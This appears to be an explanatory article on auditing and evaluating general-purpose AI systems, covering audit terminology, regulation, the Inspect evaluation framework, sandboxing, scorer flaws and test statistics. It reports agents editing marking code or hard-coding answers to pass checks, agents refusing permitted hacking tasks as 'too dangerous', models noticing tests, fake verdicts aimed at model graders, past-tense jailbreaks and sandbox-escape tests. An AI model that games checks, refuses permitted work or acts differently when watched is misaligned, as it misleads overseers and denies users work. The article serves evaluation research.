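# Auditing and Evaluating General-Purpose AI Systems

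## What it means to audit a general-purpose AI system

An audit of a general-purpose AI system is an outside party's check of a developer's claims, systems and practices against stated standards, using information that the public cannot see. A general-purpose AI system, such as ChatGPT or Claude, is an AI model and the software around it that can do many kinds of task and has no single intended use. Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable models, test their models before release. Outside organisations and government institutes also test some of these models, and during 2026 American lawmakers began to require some of this outside scrutiny.

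### Why these systems are hard to test

Testers of a general-purpose AI model cannot list all the conditions it will meet or open it up and explain its behavior, as they could with a single-purpose device like a smoke alarm. Developers make such models by deep learning, in which a program adjusts billions of numerical settings, called weights, until the model does better on a huge body of examples. Nobody writes the resulting rules by hand. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science by over 100 experts, notes that researchers often cannot trace how a particular input led to a particular output.

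So testers mostly have to try things and see what happens, and they can never try everything. Researchers have got harmful requests past a model's safety training by putting them in the past tense; a test that used only the present tense would have missed this. Bengio and colleagues also describe an experiment on models that researchers had trained further to sound warm and empathetic. These models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice. Their scores on benchmarks (fixed sets of test tasks) stayed about the same, so a business that made its chatbot friendlier in this way could not have detected the problem from those scores.

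Builders of aircraft and nuclear plants often have to meet a numerical standard of reliability. Nobody can yet offer a comparable figure for the chance that an AI model will do a specific harmful thing. Bengio and colleagues call the difference between performance in tests and behaviour in real use the "evaluation gap". It is also hard to decide what to test for in the first place. *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), from the Center for Democracy and Technology, a US advocacy group, reports little agreement about which risks are key or how they might arise.

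### Evaluation, red-teaming, audit and assurance

People in the field often use these words interchangeably, as Bogen complained in *Assessing AI* (2025). To see how they differ, suppose a developer says that its new model cannot materially help a novice make a biological weapon. In 2025, several developers could not rule out such help after testing, and released their models with additional safeguards.

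The words "cannot" and "materially" need to be defined before anyone can test the sentence, because two honest testers who read them differently could reach opposite results. "Cannot" might mean that the model lacks the knowledge, that it has the knowledge but refuses to share it, or that a separate filter blocks the answer. "Materially" implies a comparison with what the novice could do using a search engine and a textbook.

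An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, what it tends to do, or how well its safeguards restrain it. *Audit Cards* (2025), a paper on reporting evaluations, lists benchmarks, red-teaming, user studies and human uplift studies as examples. For the weapons claim, a benchmark might consist of questions about laboratory technique. It would be easy to repeat, but it would measure theoretical knowledge rather than practical ability. A human uplift study would give one group of novices the model and another group ordinary resources, then compare how far each gets with a harmless stand-in task. This would test the claim more directly because it involves novices, though the stand-in may be easier or harder than the real task. The Australian government's *Terms and definitions* uses the term more broadly, including assessments against specific criteria in which nobody runs the system.

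Red-teaming is adversarial evaluation. The US government's 2023 definition begins with "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". A red-teamer with a biology degree might pose as a vaccine researcher, or split a dangerous request into parts that each look harmless. Bogen distinguishes two purposes that call for different people. To discover harms that nobody foresaw, a company needs a broad mix of testers who are free to choose their own approach. To find out whether a given safeguard holds, it may do better with specialists and a defined protocol. The weapons claim mainly needs specialists. If they fail to break the safeguard, the developer has learned that these people did not break it in the time they had, which is some evidence, but far from proof, that it cannot be done. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) accordingly recommends combining red-teaming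 with wider testing.

An audit uses evaluations as evidence but also examines the company's conduct. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a definition in which the auditor verifies specific claims and evaluates the developer's systems and practices against relevant standards, using "deep, secure access to non-public information" for both. In the weapons case, an auditor would want to know whether the company ran its tests as described, whether it released the same model it tested, and whether it left out bad results. The auditor would also ask whether the company decided in advance what result would count as dangerous, and who judged that the model did not meet that threshold. Rerunning some of the tests, reading the release records and interviewing staff would help answer these questions.

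The standards matter because a company can make its claims so weak that they are easy to verify. Brundage and colleagues give the example "we thought about safety before deploying this system". An auditor could confirm that claim without making the public any safer.

Assurance is the confidence that an audit justifies. A reader who learns that "an independent auditor found no material help to novices" needs to know whether the auditor had two weeks with the public product or several months with an unfiltered version and access to internal documents and staff. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose grading audits by the level of assurance they provide.

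Not everyone divides the terms this way. *Audit Cards* applies "audit" to any formalised evaluation by an organisation, and distinguishes audits of models, governance and applications. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) uses "audit" for the technical check alone and "assurance" for that check combined with a review of processes, partly because "audit" sounds punitive. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration's *Glossary of Terms* (2024) restricts "audit" to independent evaluations and uses "assurance" for the justified confidence that results. A company that announces an "audit" may therefore mean anything from a benchmark run to an inspection of its management. No standard yet specifies what a rigorous audit involves, as Krywko reported in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (September 2026).

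### Who does the checking

The developer's staff have the best access to the model. They can test it at any point in training, and they can switch off its refusals to learn whether it has dangerous knowledge. But they work for a company that wants to release the product, and Brundage and colleagues describe internal pressure on safety teams to narrow their scope or sign off early.

A third party, such as the non-profit METR or the evaluation group Apollo Research, is an assessor that is neither the developer nor its customer. Third parties can bring scepticism and outside expertise, though at the end of 2025 most had the same access to models as any paying user. Some are also more independent than others. Bogen suggests looking at who controls which systems the assessor may examine, what questions it may ask, and how much of the result is made public. On that view, an outside firm that tests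 only what the developer provides and publishes only what the developer approves is not very independent, whatever its legal status. Third parties depend on developers' goodwill for access and sometimes on their funding.

Governments assess models through public bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Pre-release testing by these two has found safety problems that developers then fixed. Brundage and colleagues nonetheless want private organisations to do most of the auditing. They argue that governments struggle to hire and keep the necessary experts and to match the industry's pace, and that no single institution should hold too much power over AI oversight. Under their proposal, governments would set minimum requirements for auditors, accredit them and punish negligent work. These arguments have some merit, but several of the co-authors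 work at organisations that assess AI models, such as METR and Apollo Research, and would presumably gain from this arrangement.

### Testing a model and examining a company

An auditor may correctly find that a company's flagship chatbot gives novices no material help with biological weapons, but that finding covers only the chatbot as tested. The company may also keep an internal research version that refuses nothing, or have built a more permissive one for a particular customer. It may loosen the chatbot's filter next month. An AI agent, meaning a model that carries out long tasks with software tools, may assemble help from many steps that each look harmless. And if someone steals the model's weights, the thief can run it without the company's filter.

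Brundage and colleagues call it an "abstraction error" to judge a whole company by one component. They propose making the company the main unit of analysis and examining its computing hardware and governance as well as its models. Hardware records can reveal a large training run that the company never announced. An auditor who understands the company's governance can tell who wrote a reassuring document and what that person stood to gain from it.

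This standard is hard to meet, as its proponents admit. Assessments in 2025 dealt mostly with technical systems, often with the model alone. A narrow audit can still help a hospital evaluate a product it is buying, as long as the auditor names the version and settings examined and nobody presents the result as a judgment of the company.

### The risks an audit should cover

A novice with a biological weapon is one danger among many. Brundage and colleagues sort the risks that an audit of a frontier developer should cover into four categories:

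- Intentional misuse, in which people use a system to do harm. Weapons development belongs here, as do cyberattacks, fraud and the generation of child sexual abuse material.
- Unintended system behaviour, in which a system does something that neither its developer nor its user wanted, such as permanently deleting critical files. They also place loss of human control over AI in this category.
- Information security, which covers theft of model weights or user data, and sabotage.
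- Emergent social phenomena, which arise from people's dealings with AI systems without anyone misusing them or the software plainly malfunctioning. Emotional dependence on a chatbot is an example, and so is a chatbot's part in a user's self-harm.

The categories overlap in practice. The weapons claim concerns misuse, but it also depends on information security, since stolen weights come without safeguards.

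To check the four categories, Brundage and colleagues reviewed the 300 most recent entries in the AI Incident Database, a public log of harms and near-harms. The categories covered every entry except those that involved other kinds of AI, such as self-driving cars, and those that did no very significant harm. This suggests that the categories cover past harms well, but it is weaker evidence about harms that have not happened yet, such as a biological attack.

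The list deliberately leaves out wider changes that no single company's action explains, such as the economic upheaval AI may bring or a gradual loss of skills across society. Bengio and colleagues include effects on jobs and human autonomy in their survey of risks. The list's narrower scope makes sense for an audit, because an auditor needs a company's act or omission to examine. Existing rules are even narrower in places. Brundage and colleagues compared company policies, the California and New York laws, and the European Union's code of practice, and found that only information security was fully covered in all of them. The two state laws omitted emergent social phenomena altogether.

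### From voluntary tests to legal duties

Outside checks have often followed a disaster. The United States, for instance, began requiring drug makers to seek approval before sale only after a sulfanilamide medicine killed over 100 people in 1937. AI developers started inviting outsiders to test their systems without such a disaster. OpenAI has used external red-teamers since it launched the image generator DALL-E 2 in 2022, according to *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (2025). In 2023, a US executive order defined red-teaming and directed the National Institute of Standards and Technology to write guidelines for it.

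In November 2023, the British government held a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) records that leaders of ten countries and the European Union met there with leaders of companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. The governments agreed that they had a role in ensuring external safety testing took place. A UK government press release presented this as a move away from leaving the safety of frontier models solely to the companies. Britain and the United States set up their testing institutes at around the same time. But the agreement did not require any company to submit to testing, and by December 2025 outside assessment was still voluntary. It involved only a few developers and usually covered a single point in time, under contracts whose terms the public rarely saw. Brundage and colleagues could point to only a few early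 examples of what they would call an audit, including METR's review of Anthropic's report on the risk that its models might commit sabotage.

By October 2026, California, New York and Illinois had all enacted laws on frontier AI (AEI, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026). The Illinois act requires an independent audit every year, according to Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) expect how California implements its law to matter well beyond the state. Auditing remains voluntary at the federal level. In early December, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed with the White House to hire external auditors by the end of the month, but Stan (2026) noted in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing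 their work.

### From a claim to a response

Hiring an auditor is an early step in a process that starts with a claim, such as the one about novices and biological weapons. Someone designs a test of the claim, which requires deciding what "novice" and "materially" mean. An assessor then uses the result to draw a conclusion about the model or the company, and can easily conclude more than the result supports. Then someone decides how much to publish. Full details of a biological test might help an attacker, but readers can't check a bare statement that the model passed.

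The last step is the response. The developer may delay the release, change the model or proceed as planned, and a government may or may not intervene. In 2025, the developers who could not rule out that their models would help novices released them with additional safeguards. Someone then has to test whether those safeguards work.

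## How evaluation software runs a test

A test of a safeguard, like most other tests of a general-purpose model, runs as a computer program that gives the model tasks, marks its responses and keeps a record. Inspect is a convenient example because anyone can read its code. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) released it in May 2024 and now develops it with Meridian Labs, and the US government's testers have adopted parts of it.

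In UK AISI's *Inspect*, every test combines a dataset, a solver and a scorer. The dataset is a table of samples, each with an input (the prompt) and a target (the right answer, or guidance for marking). The solver produces an answer, and can be anything from a single call to the model to an agent that works over many turns. The scorer turns the answer into a mark. Agent tests usually also need tools and a sandbox, an isolated computing environment where those tools can run. Inspect logs the whole run.

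### A question, from prompt to mark

UK AISI's *Tutorial* includes a small set of questions about computer security. One is "What attributes should I set on cookies for strong security?" Cookies are small files that websites use to recognise returning visitors. The target answer, "secure samesite and httponly", lists three protective settings.

The solver for this test adds an instruction telling the model that it is a security expert who should answer in a few words, then calls the model once. If the model replies "HttpOnly, Secure, SameSite=Strict", the answer is right, but a program looking for the target's exact wording would mark it wrong because the order differs. So this test uses a model to mark answers.

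Inspect sends the marker the question, the reply and the target, with instructions to reason about whether the reply agrees with the target and then finish with C for correct or I for incorrect. A text-matching rule extracts the letter from the marker's response, and Inspect records 1 for C or 0 for I. The test's score is the average over all the questions.

UK AISI's *Model Grading* explains that Inspect has the model under test grade its own answers unless the evaluator names a grader. An evaluator could easily overlook this default and publish grades that the model gave itself.

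### An agent task

The tutorial's agent example is a capture-the-flag challenge, an exercise from computer security in which the player has to find a hidden string of text, the flag. The model gets a Linux machine and two tools, one for shell commands and one for Python code. It reasons about the problem, calls a tool, reads the output and goes round again. In outline, and slightly simplified, the run goes like this:

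```
for each sample in the dataset:
    sandbox  = new container with the sample's files
    messages = [instructions, sample.input]
    mark     = 0
    attempts = 3

    while attempts > 0 and messages number fewer than 30:
        reply = model(messages)
        add reply to messages
        if reply asks for a tool:
            add sandbox.run(reply.command) to messages
        if reply submits an answer:
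            if sample.target appears in the answer:
                mark = 1
                stop
            attempts = attempts - 1

    write sample, messages and mark to the log

report the average mark
```

The cookie question goes through the same outline with one call to the model, no tools and a different scorer.

The limits in this sketch affect the score. Allowing three submissions does little to inflate it when the flag is hard to guess, but would guarantee a pass on a yes-or-no question. An agent that needed 40 messages to solve the task would reach the message limit first and score zero, the same as an agent that made no progress. Adjusting such limits is part of elicitation, the work of getting a model to show its full ability.

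### Keeping the agent contained

An agent under test writes commands that nobody has reviewed, and in a hacking test some of them are attacks. Running these commands directly on the evaluator's computer could delete files or reach systems outside the test.

UK AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* describes how Inspect avoids this. Inspect stays outside the sandbox and sends in the commands that the model asks for. The model also runs outside the sandbox, usually on its developer's servers. Each sample gets its own sandbox, so an agent can't leave behind a file that helps with the next task. The usual sandbox is a Docker container, which is quick to create but shares the core of the host machine's operating system. For riskier tests, AISI provides a plugin for full virtual machines, which separate the agent from the host more strongly. AISI asks evaluators choosing a sandbox to consider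 which tools the model has, how hard it would be to break out to the host, and what the agent can reach over the network.

Inspect's default settings are fairly strict, but an evaluator can undo them by accident. According to UK AISI's *Sandboxing*, a container that Inspect configures has no network access. A custom configuration replaces that setting, so if it doesn't mention the network, the agent can normally reach the internet. Web search and some other tools run outside the container, so cutting off the container's network access doesn't affect them. AISI also tells evaluators not to rely on a restricted user account inside the container, because a capable model may gain full control of the container.

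Developers are still finding flaws in the sandbox boundary. UK AISI's *Changelog* (2026) lists several repairs from October 2026. Before one of them, Inspect could unpack archives on the host machine even when the agent controlled their contents. Before another, an agent's commands could go unrecorded in the transcript, which would have hidden them from anyone reviewing the test. When AISI released its sandboxing toolkit, it was mainly worried about accidental damage, but it was already running tests that ask an agent to break out of the sandbox.

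### How scorers go wrong

The simplest scorer in UK AISI's *Standard Scorers* checks whether the target appears anywhere in the reply. This works better for a flag than for ordinary words. In one of Inspect's teaching examples, the agent is asked whether a certain file exists, and the scorer looks for "Yes", ignoring capitals. A reply containing "yesterday" would pass, and so would a lucky guess from an agent that never checked. Stricter rules can mark correct answers wrong. If a test requires a set format, a model that knows the answer but ignores the format scores zero, so the test partly measures how well the model follows instructions. Matching rules also have bugs. Until an October 2026 fix, two of Inspect's scorers gave full marks whenever the target was blank after the program had tidied it for comparison.

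A program check goes further and tests whether the answer works. It can confirm that 2x+3 equals 3+2x, or run a set of tests on code that an agent has written. But an agent can pass the check without doing the task. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes cases in which agents copied a fix from a project's later history, returned hard-coded answers, or edited the marking code so that it reported success. Honest solutions that pass can also be poor. On SWE-Bench, a benchmark of real faults in open-source software, the projects' maintainers would have rejected about half of the solutions that passed. A bug in the check can also make an agent seem less capable than it is. One such bug in HCAST, a set of tasks from METR, lowered Claude Sonnet 4.5's result by 16%.

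People can judge things that no rule captures, such as whether advice would help a novice, but they are slow and expensive, and they disagree with each other. *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) recommends one careful marker for questions of fact, such as whether a command ran, and several for questions of judgement, such as whether an answer is harmful. Ideally the markers don't know what result the researcher expects.

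Evaluators rely heavily on models to mark free-text answers because a model can mark thousands in the time a person needs for a few. But model markers can be biased towards longer answers, and some are biased towards their own answers or those of similar models. Their marks on borderline answers can change from one run to the next. An answer may also contain text aimed at the marker, such as a fake verdict. Inspect guards against this by reading only the last grade in the marker's response. It also encloses the answer in labels containing a random code, which it generates after the tested model has finished writing, so the model can't forge the labels. Evaluators can use a panel of models and accept a mark only when more than half agree. This reduces the effect of one model's biases but doesn't remove a bias that all the models share.

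Some samples are never scored, and an auditor can't see this from the headline score. UK AISI's *Scoring Policy* gives an example with four samples. The model gets one right and one wrong, the scoring program crashes on the third, and the marker's verdict on the fourth is unreadable. Inspect reports an accuracy of 0.5, based only on the first two samples. Refusals are included in the score and count as zero by default, so an auditor can't tell from a low score alone whether a model lacks dangerous knowledge or is withholding it.

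### Checking a model marker against people

Evaluators usually check the model's labels by having people label a sample of the same material and measuring how often the two agree. The sample should include passes and failures, cases where the model's label was uncertain, and examples of every category it can assign. If the model only reports what it detects, people also need to review material it didn't flag to find what it missed.

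Dubois and colleagues ran Cybench, a set of 40 capture-the-flag tasks, and the scores were lower than they expected. They read some of the transcripts and found agents calling steps "too dangerous" or stopping halfway. They first searched for words such as "sorry" and "dangerous", but the search missed clear refusals because models refuse in many ways. So they wrote a scanner, a program that asks a model the same question about each transcript, to sort the transcripts into four groups: no refusal, partial refusal (the agent objects but makes progress), indirect refusal (it avoids the task without saying so) and critical refusal (it never tries).

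The scanner's labels were then compared with human labels on 400 samples. On the simple question of whether the agent had refused, the scanner reached an F1 score of 0.998. F1 combines the share of flagged transcripts that really were refusals with the share of real refusals that the scanner flagged, and its maximum is 1. Across all four groups, the scanner matched the human label 99.0% of the time.

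These figures are excellent, but the case is an easy one. Refusals are fairly obvious to a reader, and a single researcher supplied the labels. Evaluators should not expect the same agreement on whether an answer is harmful. They also have to repeat the check whenever they change the marking model, since another model may apply the same instructions differently.

In the comparison, some agents also gave up and said that the task was impossible or that the machine was broken, which the researchers hadn't planned for. The researchers widened "indirect refusal" to include these responses. This choice is debatable, because an agent may call a task impossible because it lacks the ability to do it. An evaluator who treated all of these cases as unwillingness would overestimate what the model could do if it tried.

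### What a second party can do with the log

An Inspect log records the model, the solver, the scorer, the settings and the exact version of the test's code. It also records each sample's input, target, output and score. For an agent task, the log includes a transcript of the instructions, the agent's messages, its commands and their results.

An auditor who distrusts the marks on the cookie questions can use only the log to read the replies or have a different model mark them, without running the tested model again. An auditor with the code and access to the model can repeat the whole test. UK AISI also provides a command that packages logs with a viewer so evaluators can publish them as a web page.

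A repeated test will seldom match the original exactly. A model's answers vary between runs, and the name of a container image may now point to a newer version. The random codes that protect the marker make each marking prompt slightly different. Software updates can also change a test. An October 2026 update to Inspect changed the order in which some tests present text and images, and UK AISI warned that results might shift. The record may also be incomplete. Kirgis and colleagues point out that it is hard to reconstruct everything an agent saw, because its instructions can come from the benchmark, the model's provider and the scaffold (the prompts, tools and loops wrapped around the model).

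Companies have reasons to keep logs private, since logs can reveal trade secrets or personal data, and published test questions can end up in the training data of later models. Kirgis and colleagues propose removing sensitive details and giving independent evaluators restricted access to the rest.

### What transcripts reveal

UK AISI's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations* uses transcripts to examine the institute's own scores for nine models on 71 private capture-the-flag tasks. The 6,390 attempts average ten per model per task, and many of the transcripts were as long as a novel. The paper reports that one agent refused in 10% of its attempts, while another triggered its provider's policy filter in 30%. Several often gave up on difficult tasks. Two agents called a tool in fewer than half of their turns, although they had been instructed to call one every turn. The score counts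 all of these as failures to hack, although few of them reveal much about hacking skill.

Sometimes the test is faulty. Kirgis and colleagues examined the airline part of τ-Bench, in which an agent deals with a simulated customer, looks things up in a database and follows a company policy. They found faults in 25 of the 50 tasks. Nine had an official answer that contradicted the policy, eight gave the simulated customer ambiguous instructions, and eight had database or marking errors. They scored 13 models by the share of tasks that an agent gets right five times out of five. When they dropped the faulty tasks, the average score rose from 20.8% to 40.0%.

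The score would also have doubled if the discarded tasks had been merely hard rather than broken, because removing half of a test's tasks doubles the score whenever nearly every agent fails them. The two averages imply that agents had passed only about 1.6% of the discarded tasks, and the researchers had started by looking for tasks that almost every agent failed. The result therefore depends on their judgement that these tasks were unfair. They checked each one by hand and later learned that another team had found many of the same faults, which makes the judgement more credible.

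Faults can raise scores too. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), a project that runs agents through many benchmarks, found that an agent included with τ-Bench's official code had real test questions among the worked examples in its prompt. The team discovered the leak only after evaluating the agent, and then removed the affected results.

NIST (2025), the US standards agency that houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, argues that whether a model meant to cheat doesn't matter for measurement. If the model solved the task in a way the evaluator didn't intend, the test may not have measured the intended skill. Loopholes are also unfair to models that follow the spirit of the instructions. NIST advises evaluators to close loopholes and state the rules clearly in the prompt. The center has three models review each transcript and combines their scores.

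It helps to distinguish successful cheating from failed attempts. *SWE-Marathon* (2026), a benchmark of very long programming tasks, used a model to rate 1,300 runs for suspicion on a scale from 0 to 1. A first questionable step, such as opening a file that contains the solution, rated about 0.3. Submitting work with a deliberate workaround for the checks rated 0.85 or more. A failed attempt doesn't inflate the agent's benchmark score, but a company considering giving the agent access to its systems would want to know about it.

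Even a fair score on sound tasks can leave out what a buyer needs to know. Kirgis and colleagues looked at 13 tasks in the repaired τ-Bench in which the customer presses the agent to break the airline's policy. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash had about the same overall score, but GPT-4 Turbo was roughly four times as likely to grant an improper refund, credit or upgrade.

One objection to analysing transcripts is that nobody can read thousands of novel-length ones, so evaluators hand them to models that have the same weaknesses as any other model marker. Another is that the analysis costs money that could pay for more tests. Kirgis and colleagues reply that spotting a described behaviour in a transcript is much easier than carrying out the task, and that evaluators learn more from reading a few logs closely than from extra runs. This reply is convincing for blatant cases, such as an edited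 marking script, but weaker for subtle ones, where Dubois and colleagues acknowledge that scanners perform less well.

### Ready-made tests and other frameworks

Few evaluators write every test from scratch. Inspect Evals, a library that AISI started in 2024 with Arcadia Impact and the Vector Institute, lets them install and run an existing benchmark with a single command. Abbas, Waggoner and Olive report in *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* that it held more than 70 tests in July 2025, and the current documentation lists over 200. Generality Labs, a London non-profit, says in *Inspect Evals* that it now maintains the library. It accepts code only from contributors it has approved in advance and asks anyone who finds a fault to upload logs that show it. A shared library makes results easier to compare, but a mistake in one test can affect everyone who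 runs it.

The documentation explains each part of Inspect with worked examples. It also comes in a version for AI coding assistants, which can now write tests and monitor them as they run. Both the documentation and the software change quickly. AISI released eleven versions in October 2026, ending with 0.3.287, so a published score is hard to interpret without the version number. Inspect Scout, a companion program from Meridian Labs, runs scanners over transcripts, including some transcripts from outside Inspect.

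Evaluators can also use software other than Inspect. NVIDIA's *Scoring* describes the company's NeMo Evaluator, in which each benchmark defines its own scorer. For users of the R programming language, tidyverse offers vitals, a package whose model-graded scorers closely resemble Inspect's. Other tools build on Inspect, such as Anthropic's Petri, which automatically generates scenarios to test hypotheses about a model's alignment.

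## What a test score supports

Suppose an agent solves 120 of 200 hacking tasks. Someone then has to work out what the 60% score means for the companies that hackers might attack. Official guidance gives little help. NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government testing institutes, published a best-practice document in July that leaves the interpretation of results out of scope. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, NIST acknowledged that consistent practices "are only beginning to emerge" and asked for comments on a draft guide by the end of March 2026.

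### The margin around 60%

The agent might have scored higher or lower on a different 200 tasks. If the tasks are independent draws from the kind of hacking the evaluator cares about, the standard error (how much the score typically varies between sets of 200 tasks) is √(0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 200), or 3.5 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side of the score, from about 53% to 67%. If the evaluator repeated the test many times with new tasks and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true success rate.

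Often the tasks aren't independent. Suppose they form 40 groups of five, each about one piece of software. An agent will tend to solve most of a group or fail most of it, depending on whether it understands the software. Statisticians correct for this with the design effect, 1 + (m − 1) × ρ, where m is the size of a group and ρ is the correlation within it. With a correlation of 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.3 = 2.2. The standard error grows by a factor of √2.2, to 5.1 points, and the interval widens to about 50% to 70%. The test is then about as informative as one with 91 independent tasks.

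Whether the score needs this margin depends on the claim. NIST's February 2026 report, AI 800-3, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, the success rate on the test's own questions, from generalized accuracy, the success rate on the wider pool of questions they represent. If the agent solves the same 120 tasks every time, its benchmark accuracy is exactly 60%. The interval of 53% to 67% describes its generalized accuracy. According to the website Future Ethics, the faults NIST found in current practice include confusing these two quantities and calculating intervals with methods that don't match the quantity reported.

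Repeating each task ten times would reduce the noise from an inconsistent agent, but the test would still have only 200 tasks. NIST recommends generalized linear mixed models, a statistical technique that estimates both kinds of variation and the difficulty of each question. NIST tried it on 22 AI models and three common benchmarks, and in many cases it measured uncertainty more precisely than the usual methods. It has this advantage only when the analyst specifies the statistical model correctly, according to the trade publication Executive Gov. Uncertainty intervals like these don't account for a faulty scorer or an agent that refused to try.

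### No failures in 500 trials

Suppose an evaluator sends a chatbot 500 dangerous requests and it refuses them all. Its failure rate may be zero, but a chatbot that failed 0.6% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of passing all 500 trials, since 0.994^500 is about 0.05. By the usual 95% standard, the evaluator can't rule out a failure rate of up to about 0.6%. A quick way to estimate this limit is to divide three by the number of trials.

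A failure rate of 0.6% would mean 6,000 failures in a million similar requests. To lower the limit to one failure in a million, the evaluator would need about three million trials without a failure. Running that many is feasible for short requests that a program can mark, but not for a hacking exercise that takes a day.

The calculation also assumes that real requests resemble the 500 in the test. Attackers search for wording that the testers missed, such as a request phrased in the past tense, so the system's failure rate against determined attackers could be far above 0.6%.

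### The number of attempts

If an agent succeeds 5% of the time on a single try and its tries are independent, it has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 tries (1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64). One evaluator could therefore report 5% and another 64% for the same agent on the same task, and both would be right. A score is hard to interpret unless the evaluator reports the number of attempts and how many had to succeed.

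An average score of 5% could come from an agent that has an independent 5% chance of solving each task on every attempt, or from one that always solves the same one task in 20 and never solves the others. The second agent's score would stay at 5% however often it tried. Evaluators can tell these cases apart by running each task several times and publishing the results for each task.

The relevant figure depends on the use. A criminal who can see at once whether an attack worked, and who loses little when it fails, can keep trying, so the 64% better reflects the danger. A business that wants an agent to process refunds needs it to work every time, and an agent that gets 90% of refunds right has a 59% chance of getting five in a row right. *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), by researchers at Princeton University, accordingly refers NIST to their work on the reliability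 of agents.

### Getting the model to show its ability

A success shows that the model can do the task under the conditions of the test. A failure is harder to interpret, because the evaluator may have used a poor prompt, left out a tool or stopped the run too early. Evaluators call this under-elicitation, and it can make a dangerous model look safe.

When AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview on simulated networks, the model's performance kept improving up to the largest budget tested, 100 million tokens. Tokens are the small chunks of text that a model reads and writes. The results don't show where the improvement would have stopped with a larger budget. An evaluator who had stopped at 10 million tokens would have underestimated the model.

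Evaluators can check for under-elicitation by raising the budget until the score levels off, reading the transcripts for refusals and tasks abandoned early, or asking a second team to try with its own prompts and tools. None of these checks proves that the evaluators have found the model's limit. People will keep improving the software around a model after its release, so an evaluator who wants to rule out an ability should leave some margin for those improvements.

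Evaluators can also overestimate what a real attacker could do with a model, by giving it a hint or resource that the attacker would lack. The result of a test without safeguards does not establish how the public product behaves.

### Questions the model has seen before

Developers train models on huge amounts of text from the web, which can include published benchmarks and discussions of the answers, a problem called contamination. A model trained on a question may answer it from memory, and its score will then overstate its skill on new questions.

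One way to check for memorized answers is to write new questions. According to *GPT-6 Astra*, an article by the Italian consultancy noze, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of exploiting software flaws, but 39% on a version rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months. Memorization may explain some of this gap, but the newer flaws may also be harder. To separate these explanations, an evaluator would need old and new questions of similar difficulty, perhaps matched by how often human experts solve them. Either way, the 100% score is no longer useful for comparison, because a better model couldn't score higher.

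Another remedy is to keep the questions secret. In July 2026, NIST launched a programme that tests models on data their developers haven't seen (PYMNTS, *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*). It will start with models that handle both images and text. But secrecy prevents outsiders from looking for faulty questions. Researchers found the faults in τ-Bench's airline tasks because they could read the tasks. Questions are also hard to keep secret when the model runs on its developer's servers, since the evaluator has to send them there.

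### Comparisons with people

A reader can tell little about a system's danger from a score of 60% without knowing how people would do on the same test. A human baseline provides that comparison, but it depends on who took the test and how hard they tried.

GPT-5 finished 25th in one of the hardest capture-the-flag contests of 2025, ahead of 93% of the human field. The team ranked third in the world finished just ahead of it, in 24th place, and the team ranked seventh finished just behind it. A top team that comes 24th has probably had a bad day or sent only some of its members, so finishing near it is weaker evidence of skill than its world ranking suggests. The 93% presumably includes many casual entrants. A more informative baseline would recruit people of known skill, pay them to make a serious effort and give them the same tools and time as the model.

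For misuse, it is often more important to compare people who have the model with people who don't, as human uplift studies do. A model may answer more questions correctly than any novice and still give novices little help if they can't follow its advice.

These studies are expensive, so they tend to be small, and a small study can easily miss a large effect. In an invented example with 40 novices in each group, 10 succeed using a search engine (25%) and 16 succeed using the model (40%). The difference is 15 percentage points with a standard error of about 10, so the 95% interval runs from −5 to +35. The researchers could truthfully report no statistically significant uplift, but their data would also be consistent with a model that more than doubles the success rate, from 25% to 60%. A developer who turned "no significant uplift" into "no uplift" would be claiming something the study didn't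 find.

The participants' skill with chatbots also affects the result. Novices who have an hour to learn how to use a model may get much less from it than a determined person would over several months. A result from one model is weak evidence about its successor.

### Measuring the right thing

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what people take it to measure. A multiple-choice quiz about computer security may measure knowledge of security well but still be a poor measure of the ability to break into a company. Adding more questions would narrow the confidence interval around the score without making the quiz a better measure of that ability.

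Brundage and colleagues want auditors to protect both construct validity (whether a test measures the intended skill) and ecological validity (how closely test conditions resemble real use). A test may call on exactly the right skill in a setting so simplified that success there doesn't carry over to real networks. Some models can also distinguish tests from real use, and may behave differently as a result.

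NIST's ARIA programme tries to evaluate AI in conditions closer to real use. According to GovCIO Media's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated*, it combines experts' annotations with feedback from human testers, and arranges the results in a tree so that evaluators can see what lies behind the overall score. In August 2026 NIST also announced a broader framework, TEVV-Athlon, for assessing the real-world effects of AI systems. But the statistical methods for such assessments are less developed than those for benchmarks. In its report on the ARIA pilot, NIST was still considering how to weight the different indicators and how to carry the uncertainty in each one through to the overall score. For now, evaluators often have to give up precision to measure something broader and more important.

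### The Zero Energy test

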